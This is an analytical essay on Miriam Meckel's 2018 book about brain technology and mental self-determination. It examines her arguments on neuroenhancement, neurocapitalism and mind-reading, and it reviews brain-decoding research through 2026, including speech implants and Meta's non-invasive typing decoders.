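# Miriam Meckel's "Mein Kopf gehört mir" (2018): brain technology and the right to one's own mind

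## What is the book, who wrote it and how was it received?

*Mein Kopf gehört mir* ("My head belongs to me") is a German non-fiction book about brain technology by Miriam Meckel, a journalist and professor of communication. Piper published the 288-page book in March 2018, according to *Own Your Mind*, New Books in German's recommendation to publishers in the English-speaking world. Meckel asks who will control people's brains once companies can read and alter what goes on in them. She covers pills, electrodes and implants, and much of the book concerns neurotechnology, or devices that record or change nervous system activity. She discusses medical uses but worries mainly that healthy people will buy better-performing brains and their colleagues will then have to keep up.

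### The author

Meckel, born in 1967, studied communication science, journalism, political science and sinology in Münster and Taipei, and worked as a journalist and newsreader for German television before becoming an academic. When she became a professor at the University of Münster in 1999, she was the youngest in Germany, according to The Ad Club's *Dr. Miriam Meckel*, a biography from an advertising-industry event. In 2001 she joined the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, as spokeswoman and state secretary, the rank just below minister. A year later she took on responsibility for Europe, international affairs and media. She has been a professor of corporate communication in Switzerland since 2005. The dates come from her University of St. Gallen staff page, *Miriam Meckel*.

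She had also written for a general readership before. *Das Glück der Unerreichbarkeit* (2007), roughly "the joy of being unreachable", is about escaping the demands of constant communication. *Brief an mein Leben* (2010), "Letter to my life", is about her own burnout and later became a television film. The 2018 book is less of a departure from these two than its subject suggests.

In October 2014 Meckel became the first woman to be editor-in-chief of WirtschaftsWoche, a leading German business weekly, as *Returning to her roots in journalism* (2014) announced on the site deutschland.de. She was its publisher by the time the book appeared, though sources disagree about her role. The Ad Club biography says she became publisher in April 2017, and Beat Balzli took over as editor-in-chief. Edenspiekermann's *The all new wirtschaftswoche.de*, a design agency's account of the magazine's new website,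 also lists her as publisher in February 2018. But Hoppen and Spitzmüller's *Brainhacking* (2017), a report on a talk she gave in May 2017, still calls her editor-in-chief, and the University of Stuttgart's *Performance check* (2018), an announcement for a reading in October of that year, calls her "editor". Both are out of date or loosely translated. Some of the confusion probably comes from her German title, *Herausgeberin*, which can mean either "editor" or "publisher".

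Meckel attacks the treatment of the brain as an economic resource, though she was herself the publisher of a business magazine. She worked in the world of performance figures and management advice, and she quotes its sayings with some familiarity.

In April 2017, Meckel changed jobs, decided in Boston to write the book, and questioned Ivanka Trump at a women's summit in Berlin. Her questions drew worldwide attention, according to New Books in German. She left WirtschaftsWoche in 2019 and in 2020 co-founded ada Learning, which Tech Europe's *Prof. Dr. Miriam Meckel* describes as a leadership academy for transformation in the age of AI.

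### The technical terms

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands or text for a computer. For example, a person can write a text message without touching the phone or speaking aloud. Sensors on the scalp or inside the skull pick up signals from the brain, software decodes what the person means to write or do, and the computer carries it out. Meckel could already point to people who had played computer games, written texts and moved a robot arm this way.

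The software does the decoding, which means inferring words, images, intentions or moods from recordings of nervous activity. It usually relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Phone dictation, for example, is trained on recordings of speech paired with transcripts until it can match new sounds to words. A decoder matches brain signals to words or movements in much the same way. Meckel makes this connection in a chapter title that moves from speech recognition through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to mind-reading.

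Neurostimulation works in the other direction, changing nervous activity with electrical current or magnetic fields, either from outside the head or through implants. The consumer version is a headset with two electrodes and an app that lets the wearer choose more energy or more calm. Hoppen and Spitzmüller report that an electrode and app of this kind cost 300 dollars in 2017. A similar device that Meckel tried in Boston left her vomiting and sleepless, and she dates her decision to write the book to that experience.

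Neuroenhancement means using drugs or devices to raise the mental performance of healthy people. Ritalin, a medicine for attention disorders, is a treatment when a patient with such a disorder takes it, but neuroenhancement when a student with no diagnosis takes it to get through exam week. The distinction between treatment and enhancement matters a good deal in this debate, but it is blurry because nobody has settled how much tiredness or distraction is part of a healthy life.

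Meckel adds two words that have no fixed technical meaning, of which "brainhacking" is the harder to define. Early in the introduction, she uses it for the idea that technical means can make one's own thinking faster, more precise and better. By the end of the introduction, she uses "neuroenhancement" for extending the brain's powers and "brainhacking" for altering them. According to Hoppen and Spitzmüller, in her 2017 talk she also applied the word to medical electrodes that give disabled people more independence. The word works best in a broad sense, as the use of technical means to change how one's own brain works.

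Her other term, "neurocapitalism", means an economy in which a person's chances in life depend on bought or optimised brain performance. Jokeit and Hess also use the term in *Neurocapitalism*, an essay in the magazine Eurozine, where they apply it to the market for drugs that act on the mind. They think this market thrives because a performance-driven society keeps confronting people with their shortcomings. Meckel makes a similar complaint but extends it from drugs to consumer electronics.

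### Thirteen stations

Meckel structures the book as a railway journey. The introduction is titled *Kopfbahnhof*, the German word for a station where the tracks end, literally "head station". She invites readers to board and think along. Thirteen chapters follow, which she calls stations. The book ends with *Endstation?* ("Last stop?"), a few pages on the telepathic human being, "alone in the universe of the mind".

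The book has three parts. Part one treats the brain as a "zone of conquest" and has chapters on what science knows about it, on the senses, on measurement and on a new "frontier movement" that wants to put mathematics in charge. Part two is about the wish to be better. Its five chapters cover self-optimisation, a round-the-clock world in which people who sleep lose out, performance pills, mind-reading, and the brainhacking that Facebook, Google and others are moving towards. Part three is about identity and freedom, with chapters on the merging of humans and machines, the manipulation of memory, mental self-determination as a human right, and the question of who changes when a brain changes.

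A free sample on the website of the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb), Germany's federal agency for civic education, contains the introduction and the first station. Meckel says there that she is not a neuroscientist and does not want to pass for one. She spoke to many researchers for the book and writes that all of them know more about the brain than she ever will. But she thinks her questions concern anyone who wants to decide for themselves what happens to their brain, so the answers cannot be left to neuroscientists alone.

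That stance shapes the writing. The first station opens with Meckel's memory of lying awake at four or five with what felt like a whole farm of aggressive chickens in her head. She immediately doubts it, because brains add to stored memories and sometimes invent them. The brain, she writes, has about 86 billion nerve cells, makes up two per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its daily energy. It consumes as much power as a 20-watt bulb, which would cost some 50 euros a year in electricity. She also borrows a question from the Harvard biologist Jeff Lichtman, who asks his students how far science has come if everything worth knowing about the brain were a kilometre long. They guess 250 metres or half a kilometre, but he puts it at just under ten centimetres.

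Meckel is also funny, often at someone's expense. The belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains annoys her, and she would like to see Luc Besson, who based the film *Lucy* on it, sued for insulting the mental faculties.

Meckel writes as a layperson, which leads to some slips. She takes from the physicist Michio Kaku a picture of the brain as a museum of evolution, with a "reptilian brain" at the back, an "old mammalian brain" further in and the cortex as the latest addition. Biologists who compare the brains of different animals have largely abandoned this scheme, because other vertebrates have counterparts of the supposedly newer regions and evolution did not add the regions in layers. She also reports that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test in 2014 by convincing enough judges that it was human, but she doesn't mention that many AI researchers disputed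 the result at the time. Neither slip undermines her main question, which is about power over the brain rather than its anatomy, but the book is not suitable as an introduction to neuroscience.

### The title

The title adapts a slogan that any German reader of Meckel's generation would recognise. In the 1970s the West German women's movement campaigned for abortion rights with the words *Mein Bauch gehört mir*, "my belly belongs to me". Meckel writes in the bpb sample that the sentence came to her years before, when she first took up the subject, and that it reminds her of an earlier struggle for self-determination that changed German society.

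She concludes from that struggle that self-determination requires more than being able to decide against something; people also need the right not to have to decide *for* something. Applied to the brain, this means that a person may be content with the intelligence they have, keep their thinking private and leave their brain intact, even when most people around them have chosen otherwise. This is an early form of the right she goes on to demand.

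The parallel with the women of the 1970s is rhetorically strong, but it has one weakness. Those women were fighting a paragraph of the criminal code, which the state could repeal. No law requires anybody to wear electrodes, and the pressure Meckel describes comes from competition and convenience, once so many people have joined in that the holdouts fall behind. A right against the state does not obviously help with that. The English title, *Own Your Mind*, loses the echo and turns a claim against other people into something more like advice.

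### Reception

Meckel presented the book's argument in public in May 2017, ten months before publication, in a talk on brainhacking at re:publica, a large annual conference on digital society in Berlin. She warned of a coming class divide between brains. Hoppen and Spitzmüller, who covered the talk for the conference's own website, relay her questions with evident sympathy and record no objections from the audience.

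Independent reviews of the finished book are hard to find, and most of the evidence for its reception comes from institutions that recommended or hosted it. New Books in German, which selects German-language titles for foreign publishers, chose it in spring 2018. The praise it commissioned called the book "powerful" and a "clarion call" for discussion, and its questions "far-reaching". The recommendation came with a sample translation by Caroline Waight. An English edition was guaranteed help with translation costs for five years, but that period has ended.

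That recommendation contrasts Meckel with the American technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argues in *The Inevitable* (2016) that people should embrace coming technological changes, including constant tracking. The two do reach different conclusions, but their starting points are closer than the contrast suggests. Meckel also believes that technologies which make life more pleasant eventually prevail, and she writes flatly that if medicine and engineering can make the brain a node in a global network, it will happen. She disagrees with Kelly about whether people should welcome that and what they should secure for themselves first.

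In two other places, New Books in German makes her book sound more extreme than it is. Its recommendation describes a brain stimulation experiment as "involving thirty-six hours without sleep", which suggests that the sleeplessness was planned, but it was an after-effect of the headset. The recommendation also says that Meckel finds the idea of a performance-raising brain chip abhorrent. She is more permissive in her introduction, where she writes that people who want to extend or alter their mental powers with drugs, electric current or a computer link may do so, and adds "So viel Freiheit darf sein" (roughly "we can allow that much freedom"). She objects to anyone else making that decision for them.

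Meckel shared a reading at the Literaturhaus in Stuttgart on 18 October 2018 with the historian Nina Verheyen, whose *Die Erfindung der Leistung* ("The invention of performance") traces how people came to think of performance as individual and objectively measurable. According to the University of Stuttgart's advance summary, Meckel thinks that self-optimisation is crossing a dangerous boundary, while Verheyen regards measures of performance as less objective than they look and wants performance to be defined socially. If Verheyen is right, a company that promises to raise mental performance by stimulating the brain has already made a contestable choice about what counts as performance.

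Meckel's later work centres on artificial intelligence, and brain technology has become a minor subject. In 2024 she and Léa Steinacker published *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere all at once"), about how AI is changing the world and what people can gain from it. According to Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *Miriam Meckel*, she is using a fellowship in autumn 2026 to explore citizens' dialogues that AI would moderate and analyse. Premium Speakers' *Miriam Meckel*, a speakers' agency profile, still lists brainhacking among the subjects of her talks and calls it "seemingly crazy".

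## Why does Meckel fear for the freedom of the mind?

Meckel opens her book with an experiment in Boston in April 2017, when she used an app to send a weak current through two electrodes on her head. The current was supposed to make her either livelier or calmer by acting on the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions such as heartbeat and digestion. By her account in the bpb sample, the test worked, giving her so much energy that she vomited several times and could neither eat nor sleep for the next 36 hours.

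Meckel had told nobody about the trial. Some days later, feeling normal again, she travelled home to Berlin, where her wife opened the door and was frightened. The spot where the front electrode had sat looked dented, as if Meckel's head had been squeezed in a vice, but she had not noticed. The mark disappeared after a few more days, but in photographs from that time she looks like a stranger to herself. She finds this a fitting metaphor for the book, because she thinks people who tinker carelessly with their brains will become strangers to one another and to themselves.

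### What one bad trial can show

The episode is weak evidence about brain stimulation. Meckel felt very ill after a session, and anyone selling such a device should want to know why. But she had no sham session, with the electrodes attached but no current flowing, for comparison, and jet lag or a stomach infection can also keep a traveller awake and vomiting. One trial also can't show how often such reactions happen. Her introduction doesn't name the device or give the strength and length of the stimulation, so nobody could repeat the test. The dent in her skin is also poor evidence of any effect on her brain.

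Other journalists had different experiences with Thync, a headset from a Boston start-up that, like Meckel's device, combined electrodes with an app. Meckel may have used a different product. In CIO's *Thync's wearable zapped my face, and I felt fine* (2015), a reporter describes twenty minutes of current in a Las Vegas hotel suite, which began with a pinch and did no harm. The presenter in WBEZ's *Zapping Your Brain To Bliss* became too calm to ask scientists coherent questions. Brian Blum, writing in the Jerusalem Post, noticed little difference and wondered about the placebo effect. Because these experiences vary so much, only controlled trials could settle what the current does.

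A further difficulty for the whole book is that the future Meckel fears requires devices that work, and the Boston device failed. She says that the brain is poorly understood, and quotes the neuroscientist Moran Cerf's remark that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. If she is right about how little we know, nobody will soon be selling reliable improvements to the brain, and no class of superior thinkers will leave everyone else behind.

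Meckel could answer that the pressure depends more on belief than on results. A student who thinks half the class takes Ritalin has a reason to take it too, whether or not it raises anyone's marks. On that reading, Boston is a warning about the worst case, in which people feel obliged to use something that harms them and doesn't work.

### From step counters to a "Hirnprekariat"

Meckel's argument about society starts with a saying attributed to the management theorist Peter Drucker, that you can't manage what you can't measure. Drucker had companies in mind, but Meckel thinks people now run their lives by it. Fitness bands count steps, calories and stress, and once people have a number, they can compare it with other people's and want a better one. The Quantified Self, a network of self-tracking enthusiasts, has the motto "self knowledge through numbers". People started by trying to improve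 their bodies, with smoothies and gyms that promise fitness from twenty minutes of electrical muscle stimulation a week. They then moved on to their brains, first with Dr Kawashima's puzzle games and later with pills and electrodes.

People who measure themselves don't always go on to optimise themselves, and many stop using their fitness bands. Optimising is much harder to avoid when somebody else does the measuring. An employee, for example, can't simply stop using an employer's tracker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the law professor Nita Farahany discussed how employers might use neural data to track workers' productivity or exploit their emotional states in negotiations.

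Meckel argues that once people treat the brain as a productive resource, they change their idea of what a person is. Only fast thinkers get ahead, and the rest have to find ways of upgrading themselves. She thinks this is a mistake even if productivity is the goal. Someone who sits down determined to have a brilliant idea for a text or a start-up, she suggests, will feel pressure and then frustration, but the idea won't come. A device that makes people quicker or more alert may therefore improve what is easy to measure without improving the thinking that people value most.

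People then adopt the technology because it is convenient, without anyone having to impose it. Meckel's everyday examples are the smartphone as a remote control for life, the fridge that reorders vegetables and the car that picks the fastest route. Each saves a little effort and takes over a small decision. She calls them first steps towards an *Entmündigung* of thinking, using the old German legal term for declaring an adult unfit to manage their own affairs. A brain-computer interface would likewise save people the trouble of typing. She admits the appeal, saying she could have thought the book into the computer much faster than she typed it.

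In Meckel's scenario, so many people eventually join in that those who resist are left behind. Some cannot afford to join, and for them she coins the word *Hirnprekariat*, or "brain precariat", after the term for people in insecure work. Those who find a connection to the brain data cloud too expensive at 299 euros a month are left, she writes, with Hartz IV for the grey cells. Hartz IV was the basic benefit for the long-term unemployed, and in 2018 it paid a single adult 416 euros a month on top of housing costs. Her imaginary subscription would have taken more than 70 per cent of that allowance.

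She had made the same argument more harshly at re:publica in May 2017. The conference's *pre:view* (2017) lists her talk as "Mein Kopf gehört nicht mehr mir" ("My head no longer belongs to me"), which the book's title reverses. She told the audience that society had split first along social lines, then along digital ones, and would next split along neural ones. Hoppen and Spitzmüller report her prediction that people who couldn't afford a brain implant would find neither a good mood nor a job. She also described an experiment in which researchers had used brain implants to transfer learning to rats, and asked how people would know which thoughts were their own if the same became possible in humans. She wanted a wide public debate before implants became normal, and she thought there was still time for one.

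### Does convenient technology always win?

Much of this depends on her claim that technologies prevail in the end if they make life more pleasant. History seems to support her partly because people forget the technologies that failed. Concorde halved the time of an Atlantic crossing, but airlines retired it in 2003 because it cost too much to run. Her own forecasts have also been only partly right. She expected all everyday objects to be online within a few years and self-driving cars to follow a few years later. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, but most people still decide when to buy groceries themselves instead of leaving it to connected devices.

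The closest comparison is spectacles with built-in cameras. Google stopped selling its Glass spectacles to consumers in 2015, after many people had objected to being filmed by them. Meta has since sold millions of camera spectacles, so the public seems to have delayed accepting a convenient device rather than refused it. I think this supports Meckel's view, though only for devices that people can take off.

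Implants are less convenient because they require brain surgery. Schleim (2025) points out how rare they still are compared with the boom in artificial intelligence: Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reached only its second patient in August 2024. If convenience spreads a technology, headsets and wristbands will spread long before anything that requires an operation. Meckel's introduction does not separate the two kinds of device, and her talk focused mostly on implants, which are less likely to become widespread.

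Meckel's argument would work equally well with a weaker claim, that *some* device will become common enough to make refusing it difficult, as the smartphone has for anyone who wants to use a bank or board a train. If she is wrong, a society that prepared for the change has lost little, whereas failing to prepare for a change that does come would be harder to undo. In Handelsblatt's *Sollen Hirnsignale künftig mit dem Handy verschmelzen, Herr Faisal?*, an interview about merging brain signals with phones, the neuroscientist Aldo Faisal raises the problem of a person who connects themselves to one company's product while their brain adjusts to it over time. Unlike changing phones, switching to another company's implant might mean another operation and learning to use the device all over again.

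### Would enhancement have to widen inequality?

Meckel's smartphone example conflicts with her argument about class. She uses it to show that convenient technology reaches nearly everyone, but the *Hirnprekariat* consists of people who can't afford brain technology. Electronics usually become cheaper, and the mood device she described at re:publica already cost no more than a phone. A government could also pay for enhancement, as health insurers pay for hearing aids. If a device helped slow thinkers more than quick ones, it would narrow the gap between them.

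So enhancement could create a neural class divide, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. That depends on the price, who pays and whom the devices help most. Meckel uses 299 euros as an illustration and doesn't estimate what such a service would cost.

Meckel could make a better argument that doesn't depend on price. Jobs and university places go to whoever does better than the other applicants. If every applicant buys the same improvement, their ranking stays the same, but all of them have paid for it and taken the risks. Only someone who declines falls in the ranking. Free headsets for everyone would therefore abolish the underclass of those who can't pay, but make life worse for those who don't want to take part, because they could no longer give the price as a respectable excuse. This argument fits her title better than the cloud subscription does, because the right she cares about is the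 right to leave one's brain alone, which a subsidy can't protect.

The argument has limits, since thinking is not only a competition. If all doctors made fewer mistakes, their patients would benefit even though no doctor gained an advantage over the others. Meckel says little about such gains when she discusses healthy people, though she readily acknowledges them for paralysed patients and medical research.

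### Who gets to look inside?

Meckel also fears that other people will gain access to the mind. She writes that an essential part of freedom is that others can't see everything a person feels and wants. She quotes *Die Gedanken sind frei* ("Thoughts are free"), a German song from around 1780 in which no hunter can shoot a thought with powder and lead. She thinks the hunt for thoughts has now begun, and that it requires only a brain-computer interface.

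Meckel argues briefly that companies have a reason to build a mind-reading device whether or not anybody has settled the rules. She says that access to thoughts promises new markets, and that the first company with a marketable device will start a contest worth billions. She is less definite about a trade in the thoughts themselves. She asks who would own the copyright in a thought that someone had read out of a person's head and processed further, and whether there will be a data protection regulation for thoughts, but she leaves both questions open.

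Meckel mentions the state only when she asks how people can prevent the mere technical possibility from giving rise to a "thought police" like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. She names no government and doesn't explain how data from a consumer headset would reach the police. Orwell's police watched people through screens and looked for disloyal expressions, whereas the devices Meckel imagines would have access to the brain itself.

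Meckel doesn't explain how the police might get brain recordings, but a company could store them for its own purposes and the police could then ask for them. Farahany also discussed the use of neural data in interrogations and criminal prosecutions with 80,000 Hours, so Meckel's question was reasonable, even if she did little with it.

The erosion of autonomy, which Farahany, Kennaway and Bösel (2025) discuss in *Die wirkliche Gefahr liegt in der Erosion der Autonomie*, may be a quieter but more urgent danger than the reading of whole thoughts. Consumer products increasingly record electrical signals from the brain and muscles. One of their examples is a wristband that reads muscle signals and could detect the first tremor of a brain disease, or words that the wearer forms but decides not to type. Meckel's market argument would apply to such a device even though it needs no electrode on the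 head.

### Brains and computers

Meckel thinks the wish to upgrade the brain rests on a bad comparison with the computer. She argues that people have always explained the mind through the technology they had. They began with clay figures brought to life by God, followed by hydraulic fluids, Thomas Hobbes's mechanical processes in the 17th century and Hermann von Helmholtz's telegraph in the 19th. Today they use the computer, with thoughts as its software. She quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, whose posthumous book *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) calls the nervous system "prima facie" digital, and replies that this is unfortunately false. But von Neumann was more careful than she suggests, since he goes on in the same book to describe the nervous system as a mixture of digital and analogue processes.

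Such comparisons have gone out of fashion before, but that doesn't prove the latest one wrong. To argue against it, Meckel points to differences between people and computers. A brain develops over years through genes, upbringing and habit, and a person needs other people. A computer can stand in a corner for years without becoming depressed, and shouting at it doesn't upset it. Computers need no upbringing and data need no socialisation, she writes, and they always function the same.

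Meckel worries about what follows from comparing the brain to a computer. If the brain were a computer, people could improve it with faster processors and more memory, which is roughly what the enthusiasts promise. The information systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff objects similarly in *Wirtschaftsinformatikerin widerspricht Musk* (Carstens, 2022), saying that nobody can upload apps into a brain as if it were a hard disk. Meckel also thinks the comparison is backwards, because human brains produced the computer and people now use it as the standard for judging brains. By that standard, someone who hesitates or thinks slowly counts as defective.

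Meckel doesn't keep to her own rule. She borrows Kaku's comparison of the brain to a large company, with the prefrontal cortex as head of planning, and gives the brain the top energy rating for refrigerators. The company comparison fits poorly with her objection to treating the brain as an economic resource. Her fear of mind-reading has a similar problem, because she writes that people will be able to simply read thoughts out, as if thoughts were files on a disk. The fear doesn't depend on that picture, though, since decoding needs only reliable patterns in the brain's signals, whether or not the brain is a computer.

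Meckel's description of computers doesn't fit the language models of 2025 and 2026. Developers train these models on huge quantities of selected and filtered human writing, then train them further with examples and ratings until they answer helpfully and politely. This can loosely be called an "upbringing", and Meckel uses many of her own terms just as loosely. The models also don't always function the same way. Their word choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

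Some of the contrast remains. The developer trains the model, and each customer gets a copy that works immediately, much as Meckel describes buying a computer. Nobody can copy an adult brain this way. The need for other people, which she considers the most important difference, is also more convincing than her remark about upbringing, since a model doesn't get lonely when nobody writes to it.

At the end of the first chapter, Meckel finds it ironic that engineers are teaching computers to learn from experience and so become more human, while people are supposed to think faster and more predictably and so become more like machines. Her point about computers has held up very well, but it undermines her statement a few pages earlier that computers always function the same way.

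Meckel's refusal to call what machines do "thinking" is harder to defend now than it was in 2018. She appeals to Plato's description of thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, but she also grants that, from a constructivist point of view, a computer she couldn't tell from a person would be at least as clever as she is. Her main argument doesn't depend on this refusal, though. Even if machines think, and do it faster, people don't have to measure their own worth by speed. If anything, there is less reason to pay people for speed when machines provide it cheaply.

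But it can also make people more anxious to keep up, and merging with machines is supposed to help them do so. Meckel describes enthusiasts who want to connect human brains to a worldwide network, where ordinary computers would do the dull work while the brains moved toward a "hyperintelligent" future. In the title of her later chapter on the merger, Meckel asks who is taking over whom. So far people have mostly added machine intelligence from outside the head. In December 2024 OpenAI began selling a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for 200 dollars a month, which is uncomfortably close to Meckel's brain cloud. Neurocapitalism could arrive this way, without electrodes in the brain.

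Meckel has since become more cheerful about AI. Premium Speakers, the agency that offers her talks, quoted her in March 2024 as calling herself generally optimistic and dismissing predictions of an imminent end of the world as "bullshit". She had told the magazine Spiegel that AI could help people reach a new level of civilisation if they followed certain rules, but that without them they would get a dystopia in which truth counted for nothing. She also said that people who want to keep up in a more complex world "need to expand our human intelligence", although in 2018 she had treated the need to keep up as the threat. She may well have meant expanding it through education, since her company sells training courses.

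## How much of what she feared can brain technology do now?

Since 2018, researchers have made much more progress on reading the brain than on altering it. By 2026, a paralysed man had communicated almost two million words through electrodes in his brain. Researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) could recover most of the words in a sentence as a person typed it, using sensors outside the skull. Both systems decode words that a person is trying to produce. Nobody can yet turn spontaneous thoughts into accurate sentences, and no pill or headset has created the class of superior thinkers that Meckel imagined.

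### How a decoder learns

To train a decoder, researchers record a person's brain while the person does something known, such as typing a given sentence. They match each stretch of the recording to the right word or letter, let a program find patterns that connect the two, and test it on recordings they didn't use for training.

*Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Meta's researchers did this for a system called Brain2Qwerty. They recruited 35 skilled typists in Spain. Some wore a cap with 64 electrodes that measured electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Others sat in a scanner with 306 sensors that measured the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), and five people did both. Each volunteer read a sentence of five to eight words, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory. While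 they typed, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with every keystroke. This kept their eyes still so that eye movements from reading wouldn't contaminate the signal.

The keyboard registered every key press, so the researchers could easily match the recordings to letters. For each press, they took half a second of brain activity, starting 200 milliseconds before the key went down. One neural network learned which patterns across the sensors went with which letters, and part of it adapted to each participant. A second network used the rest of the sentence as context. A language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia then adjusted the result towards likely strings of letters, much as autocorrect does on a phone.

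The testing is easy to get wrong. If the same sentences appear in training and in the test, a program can score well by recognising them. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the data behind one well-scoring system, NeuSpeech, allowed this overlap. Meta's researchers reduced the risk by grouping similar sentences when they divided their data.

The language model can also mislead, because it can produce a plausible sentence from very little information. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) checks for this by giving the decoder artificial signals with the same average and spread as real recordings but no information about the word the person perceived. If a decoder does just as well on those, its sentences aren't based on brain activity.

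### Reading with implants

The best results still require surgery. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates the speech sounds every 80 milliseconds and assembles them into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. He used the system at home for over 3,800 hours without a researcher present, averaging 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

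When he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. In everyday use, it got 53 per cent of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and often ran several sentences together, which gave the decoder more chances to make errors. Even so, the everyday figure is a better guide to life with such a device.

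He is also trying to be understood, whereas Meckel worries about words that people keep to themselves. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested this more directly with four people who had severe speech impairments and implanted electrodes, including the man in the home study. Three of them imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent.

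The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows before reproducing it with a joystick. A program could identify the arrows she was holding in mind from activity in her speech area with better than chance accuracy, probably because she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows as words than when they asked her to picture them. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and a decoder that could output only numbers produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

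When people thought more freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues conclude that they couldn't decode complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thought. They add that better recording technology might make this possible, but that some people's inner monologue may never take a form that such a decoder could use.

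This supports a narrower version of Meckel's fear. Inner speech and attempted speech produce similar patterns in the same brain area, so a device built to help someone talk could pick up words they meant to keep private. In these experiments, decoders trained only on attempted speech recognised inner speech better than chance. The researchers found two ways to reduce this risk. One was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, though they tested this only on recorded data. The other was to keep the decoder locked until the user thought of a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the lock responded correctly 98.75 per cent of the time.

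Implants are demanding to use. The man in the home study has wires passing through his skin, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment. Training has become easier, though. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded two people's attempted finger movements after as few as 30 practice sentences.

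### Reading from outside the head

The accuracy of brain-reading without surgery depends heavily on the equipment. In the published version of the Brain2Qwerty study, the system got 29 per cent of characters wrong with the magnetic scanner and 65 per cent with the electrode cap, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported 32 and 67 per cent, and even the best volunteer with a cap had an error rate of 61 per cent. Consumer headsets that record brain activity usually rely on scalp electrodes too, so the devices Meckel's readers could most easily buy use the less accurate method.

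With an error rate of 29 per cent, only about 18 per cent of five-letter words would be correct if the mistakes fell at random. The real share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster, but many sentences would still be hard to read.

Meta's second version improved on this considerably. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people in a magnetic scanner for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39 per cent. For the best participant, half the decoded sentences contained at most one wrong word. According to the article *Text without typing*, the system first turns brain activity into characters, then combines these into words and corrects the words with a language model adapted for the task.

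Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61 per cent word accuracy in decoding what people type, compared with 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. That is a large advance, but typing is relatively easy to decode because it involves practised finger movements. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reviews attempts to decode speech, often from people listening to recordings, and puts the best word error rate for whole sentences at 88 per cent. A machine that recovers most of what someone types may therefore recover very little of what they hear, let alone what they think.

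Meta wants to help people whose brain injuries prevent them from communicating, but its volunteers were typing, which many such patients can't do. The scanner is another obstacle, and The Decoder reports that Meta's team hopes to use portable magnetic sensors that work at room temperature. It also reports that the system kept nearly all of its accuracy with half the sensors.

More data would also help, but with diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling adds roughly the same gain. If going from ten to twenty hours in the scanner improves accuracy by a certain amount, improving it by that much again takes another twenty hours.

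### From typing by thought to a wristband

Facebook had more ambitious plans when Meckel was starting her book. In April 2017, the month of her Boston trial, the company announced that it wanted people to type 100 words a minute by thinking, without an implant. At the time, people with implants could type eight words a minute, according to Fortune's *Facebook is working on some brainy technology* (2017). Regina Dugan, who ran the project, said users might text a friend without taking out their phone.

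In *BCI milestone* (July 2021), Facebook announced that it was ending its own work on typing by imagined speech and had no interest in products that required implanted electrodes. It had built a headset that used near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood, an indirect sign of activity. It had also funded implant research at the University of California, San Francisco, in which a man who had been unable to speak for more than 16 years answered "Hello" on a screen by trying to say it. Mark Chevillet, who had led the research, said that for consumer uses there was "a very long way to go", according to Futurism's *Facebook Abandons Plans for Mind-Reading Headset*. Five years later, even the man in the home study, with 256 electrodes in his brain, communicates at little more than half the speed Facebook wanted from a headset.

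The company turned instead to signals measured at the wrist. In 2019 it had bought CTRL-labs, a start-up developing bracelets that detect the electrical signals of muscles in the arm. When someone decides to move a finger, the brain sends a command down the arm, and sensors at the wrist can pick up the resulting muscle activity even if the movement is very small. In August 2026 Meta began letting early-access users of its display glasses handwrite by this method, according to Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026). The wearer can write to an AI assistant without speaking.

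Meckel was right that a large company would pursue silent typing and sell it as a convenience. She expected the connection to run through the brain, but Meta found it easier to use signals at the wrist. Facebook described these signals as movements a person has "already decided to make", but a sensitive wristband might also detect the beginnings of a movement that the wearer abandons, a danger Farahany and her co-authors raise. It would still not detect a thought that never reaches the muscles.

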